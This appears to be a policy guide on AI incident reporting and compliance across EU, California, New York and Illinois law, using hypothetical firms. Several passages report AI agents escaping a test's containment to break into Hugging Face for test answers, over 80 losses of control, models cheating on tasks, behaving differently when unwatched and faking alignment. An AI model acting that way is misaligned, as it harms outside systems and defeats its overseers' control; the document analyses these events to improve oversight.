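Authorities can learn little from a reporting system that collects only disasters. From 1 January 2027, California must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The first summary may contain very little, because the state judged that the best-known incident of 2026 fell below the reporting threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

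*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near-misses as incidents, alongside events that caused harm. The argument for this is strong because luck often decides whether a failure causes harm. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the answers to their test. If they had inferred that the answers were on a hospital's servers, the same containment failure could have injured patients. An authority that receives reports only of actual harm would learn about the fault too late to prevent those injuries.

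Hennis notes that the Code of Practice mentions near-misses three times, as a reason for a developer to revisit its framework, update its report on a model or identify new risks. But the developer mostly keeps this information in its own files, so other developers don't learn from it.

One objection is that near-miss reports would overwhelm the authorities. The workload depends heavily on how a near-miss is defined. Suppose Firm B's 300 agents together take 12,000 actions a day. If one action in 10,000 is a near-miss, the firm would report about 440 a year. Ten such developers would send 4,400 reports, and if each took three hours to review, the authority would need about eight full-time staff, which is affordable. If one action in 100 counted as a near-miss, it would need nearly 800.

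Companies also have reason to resist reporting because a candid report can become evidence against them. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, drew on the company's own account. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission, like the Code, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That makes filing less risky, but others can still use the facts in the report.

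Aviation deals with this problem by rewarding early reports. Under a long-standing American scheme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar scheme for AI, regulators could waive penalties for a near-miss that a developer reports promptly, while leaving the developer fully liable for harm to other people and for anything it conceals.

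Other proposals would make only some reports compulsory. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a plan that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but leave reports of near-misses voluntary. This would be easier to pass, but reporting an escape like the one in July might again be voluntary. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's systems without permission or somebody steals a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers could then report lesser near-misses confidentially every three months.

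Confidentiality also has drawbacks. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The exemption makes sense because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, but it also means that other developers may repeat the mistake and the public can't tell whether the authority acted on the report. Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 break-ins comes from companies and investigators who chose to publish.

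New York's annual summaries, which start in 2028, will be anonymised like California's. Anonymity that works well for thousands of pilots works badly for a handful of laboratories. Anyone who read about an agent that escaped a hacking test and attacked a model-sharing site would recognise OpenAI, and other developers would learn almost nothing from a summary vague enough to hide the company. Independent Australia carried a proposal to give regulators full confidential reports and publish standardised summaries. For frontier models, those summaries should describe the technical failure in detail once the developer has fixed it, even if readers can guess whose model it was.

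## Meeting several laws with one set of practices

From 1 January 2027, Firm B will owe duties to the EU, California, New York and Illinois all at once. If it ran a separate programme for each, four teams would describe the same model in four sets of documents, and a regulator could use any contradiction between the documents against the firm. It is cheaper and safer to carry out each practice once, to the strictest rule that applies, and keep a short list of anything the other laws require that this rule doesn't cover.

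### The practices side by side

Firm B first decides who is responsible for what. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must allocate four kinds of responsibility, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Firm B, a board committee has oversight and the head of research owns the risks her models create. The safety officer supports her and monitors the results, and an internal auditor who doesn't report to either of them checks the work. The firm must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It can use the same allocation in the frameworks that the states require.

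The first table compares the laws.

| Practice | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Does the strictest rule cover the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification record | Intended purpose for systems; risk tiers and a reasoned decision for models | Published thresholds and summaries of assessments | Much the same as California | Similar; check the wording | No. Use and capability need separate records |
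| Weight security | Security goal covering at least outside criminals and insiders | Explain how the firm secures unreleased weights | Much the same | Similar; check the wording | Yes, the Code's goal does |
| Data controls | Article 10 for high-risk systems; training-content summary and copyright policy for general models | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Check the act | Only the EU has detailed rules |
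| Internal-use rules | Code: explain how the model helps to build other models | Section in the framework, plus regular summaries to the state | Much the same | Similar; check the wording | Mostly. One report can serve several authorities |
| Staff channel | Internal channel that also protects contractors | Anonymous channel with monthly updates | Check state employment law | Check the act and state employment law | No. Combine the EU and California rules |
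| Incident plan | Report serious incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Report critical safety incidents | No. The triggers differ |
| Public framework | Full framework to the AI Office; public summary where needed | Publish it and follow it | Much the same | Publish it, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Partly. Use the Code for content and the states for publication |

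Firm B lets contractors and former staff, whom EU law protects, use the anonymous reporting channel that California requires. It acknowledges each report within seven days and sends an update every month, so one channel satisfies both laws. The incident rules are harder to combine, because the Code requires firms to report a theft of model weights even if it has hurt nobody, while California doesn't.

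The state columns don't apply to Firm A because its training is far below those laws' threshold. The firm has to reconcile the AI Act with data-protection law and any certificates its customers ask for.

Those certificates are usually based on voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST has separate frameworks for AI risk, cybersecurity and, since October, control incidents. ETSI EN 304 223 is a European baseline for securing AI models and systems.

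| Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST frameworks | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification record | Assess the effects on people and society | Describe the context and measure the risks | Model the security threats |
| Weight security | Little that is specific to weights | General catalogue of security controls | List and protect models as assets |
| Data controls | Record sources, quality and preparation | Track sources and test for bias | Document sources; delete data securely |
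| Internal-use rules | Set objectives and processes for responsible use | Define roles and human oversight | Log and monitor the system's behaviour |
| Staff channel | A process for reporting concerns | A culture in which staff raise risks | Security training, but no staff channel |
| Incident plan | A plan for telling users | The ten practices of October 2026 | Incident and recovery plans |
| Public framework | An AI policy, which need not be public | None | Only a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities |

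Firm A could base its whole programme on ISO's rules for data and complaints and ETSI's rules for protecting files. Firm B must also choose one of RAND's security levels, because none of these rules specifies how strong an attacker a firm's defences must withstand.

### One internal-use report for three regimes

California and New York require large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Code of Practice requires signatories to tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they secure it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single report that would serve all three regimes. The paper came out in April, before Illinois passed its law, so Firm B has to check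 that state's requirements itself.

The report is a safety case for using the model inside the company. It covers two threats: the model may do harm on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor may misuse, steal or alter it. For each threat, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Firm B's evidence might look like this:

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
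|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts on its own | Share of the firm's engineering tasks it can do; whether it can tell a test from real use; how much of its reasoning people can read | How it behaves when it seems unwatched; cheating on tasks; the message-board episode | Permissions of 300 agents; share of code that enters products without human review; 59 of 59 planted incidents caught |
| An insider misuses or steals it | Help with weapons beyond what public models give; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Vetting, broken security rules, number of staff flagged | 25 testers with the version without safeguards; 20 people who can copy the weights |

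The firm shouldn't rely on one column alone. An argument that the model lacks the means to do harm weakens as the model becomes more capable. An argument that it lacks the opportunity is strongest when people regularly try to break the controls and fail. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

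Firm B then asks three questions to decide when to report:

1. Is the internal model riskier than anything the firm has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or learned in a new way?
2. Has anything undermined the last safety case?
3. Have three months passed since the last report?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the guide recommends an update within 14 days. A significant, unforeseen safety incident should also prompt a new case. If Firm B counts the message-board episode as such an incident and the engineer reported it on 1 March, the update is due by 15 March. The states would then learn of an event that fell below their threshold for incident reports. However, the 14-day deadline is only a recommendation, and the state laws give developers wide discretion over what the summaries contain.

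The finished report gives the regulator the full argument, the strongest counterarguments to it, its uncertainties and a reason for any missing evidence. A technical annex describes the methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The public gets a redacted summary of the part about AI misbehaviour. The part about insiders goes into a confidential annex, because a list of gaps in vetting or monitoring would help a thief. The firm should consider whether a misbehaving AI could read the report.

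The guide's central test is whether internal use adds meaningfully more risk than public AI systems already pose. One weakness is that a developer can pass this test while the total risk rises, if public models become more dangerous. The Code also requires a signatory to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, so Firm B should report the total risk as well as the risk its internal use adds.

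Firm B may soon have to disclose more about its use of AI in research. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed such a rule in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A firm that follows the guide would already have useful figures, such as how much computing it uses for experiments designed by AI models and for those designed by people.

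Firm B still sends its report to each authority separately. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would reduce the filing but put sensitive reports from several laboratories in one place.

### Presumption of conformity

European standards bodies write harmonised standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. If Firm A follows one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. This helps because much of the Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which a small firm can't easily interpret alone.

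The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

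Firm A can therefore obtain a presumption for its quality management but not for its training data or its tests. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 gives it no presumption, although that standard overlaps in subject with EN 18286. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a post by the German consultancy Dr. Datenschutz, discusses the two together. The firm's duties begin in a year, so it shouldn't wait for the remaining standards. It can adopt EN 18286 now, build its other records from the text of the Act, and adjust them as those standards appear.

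Firm B has no harmonised standard to follow. By October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is a practical way to show compliance, but it doesn't create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

Standards with legal force also raise a question of accountability, because legislators do not write them. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

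### What compliance costs a smaller developer

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. If a working day costs Firm A €600, that pays for 40 to 67 days, or about two to three months of one person's time. Spread over 40 customers, the added cost is about €600 to €1,010 each.

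Firm A should probably budget for the top of that range or more. The estimate covers only the extra cost of the Act, so a firm that already has a quality system and good data records will pay less than one that starts with neither. If Firm A later built two more high-risk tools, the estimate for all three would be €71,550 to €121,200. The firm could save some of that by using the same quality system, data register and incident process for all of them.

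The state frontier laws cost Firm A nothing directly. For Firm B, the paperwork costs little compared with the $134 million it spent on pre-training. Its main burdens are slower research and paying staff to review alerts.

### Registration, audits and fines

Firm A registers its tool and declares that it conforms, but needs no outside approval before selling it. National authorities can inspect the records afterwards.

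The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. New York will require large frontier developers to register. California relies mainly on its Attorney General, who can sue a large developer that breaks the law or its own published framework.

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of AI laboratories' safety practices from 2028. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other US jurisdiction required such audits. Suppose Firm B's framework contains 120 commitments and the firm has broken six of them. An auditor who checks 30 at random has an 83% chance of finding at least one broken commitment. Firm B should therefore keep a register listing an owner and evidence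 for each commitment, and leave out of its framework any promise it can't prove it has kept.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | A tool that reads job candidates' emotions from their faces |
| EU, most high-risk duties | €15 million or 3%; the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms | €600,000 for Firm A, if its turnover is €20 million |
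| EU, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | $27 million for Firm B, on revenue of $900 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $3 million for three violations |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million |

A single breach could thus cost Firm B 27 times as much in Europe as in California. Even the maximum European fine is about a fifth of what the firm spends on one pre-training run, so an order to withdraw the model would hurt it more than the fine.

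### Allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. The framework committed the company to rating every new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first in preview and then in full, and later GPT-6 Astra. The models' system cards did not include these ratings.

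OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't include an assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI may have rated the models privately, but that would answer only half of the complaint, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments as well as follow their frameworks. The dispute also shows the danger of writing a second framework just for regulators. Firm B should publish one framework, with a table that translates its levels into the terms of each law.

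California's lawsuit of 16 November is broader. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Attorney General also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

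OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

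The title of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, a court can impose $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If it counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them, and those remedies could matter much more. Firm B can't assume that obeying the frontier-AI laws will protect it from liability under older ones.

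### Whether transparency is enough

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes similar reasoning behind SB 53, that disclosure will provide the information later policy needs. These are good reasons to begin with transparency, but they don't show who should check what companies publish.

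*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that companies should design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step, but says California should build up its capacity for evaluation and obtain enough information about serious incidents. Two of the report's writers have since moved to Anthropic and to the state office that receives incident reports, so the group has close ties to both sides of the system it describes.

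Americans for Responsible Innovation is much more critical of SB 53, at least as a template for federal law. It argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, no minimum standard for a company's commitments and no emergency powers. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale, and it lets a developer drop a commitment by publishing a new framework.

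The events of 2026 mostly support this criticism. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards because both were public, which is a success for transparency. But the state says it learned from OpenAI, during an investigation, about the 80 losses of control, and it is unclear whether SB 53 required a report even on the attack on Hugging Face. New York no longer offers much of an alternative. Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised the RAISE bill for requiring reasonable safeguards, but according to Delaney and colleagues, the act that takes effect in January has substantially the same text as California's law, and it sets no minimum standard either.

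Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing and that one federal law should override it. For frontier developers, the state laws are fairly consistent so far. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws deliberately, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A single federal law would still save work, but Congress updates laws slowly. The law would have to let an agency change its definitions, or the country could be left with a threshold that no longer covers the most capable models.

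California may soon change its own law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1, that she introduced on 7 December. It would:

- extend incident reports to losses of control like those of the summer
- require those reports within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are in imminent danger
- make developers assess catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release
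- place evaluators chosen by the state inside large developers
- let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders
- strengthen protection for whistleblowers

The bill would fill most of the gaps that critics have identified, but embedded evaluators would need access to the models and findings that Firm B is trying to keep within a small group. The firm would have to vet the evaluators and log their access like anyone else's, without using those rules as an excuse to keep them out.

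AB 1 would also define a large developer by its spending on frontier research, with a threshold of $100 million a year, instead of by revenue. Firm B's pre-training run alone would put it over that threshold, even in a year with no revenue. Building its incident plan around a 24-hour deadline now means it won't have to rebuild the plan if the bill passes.
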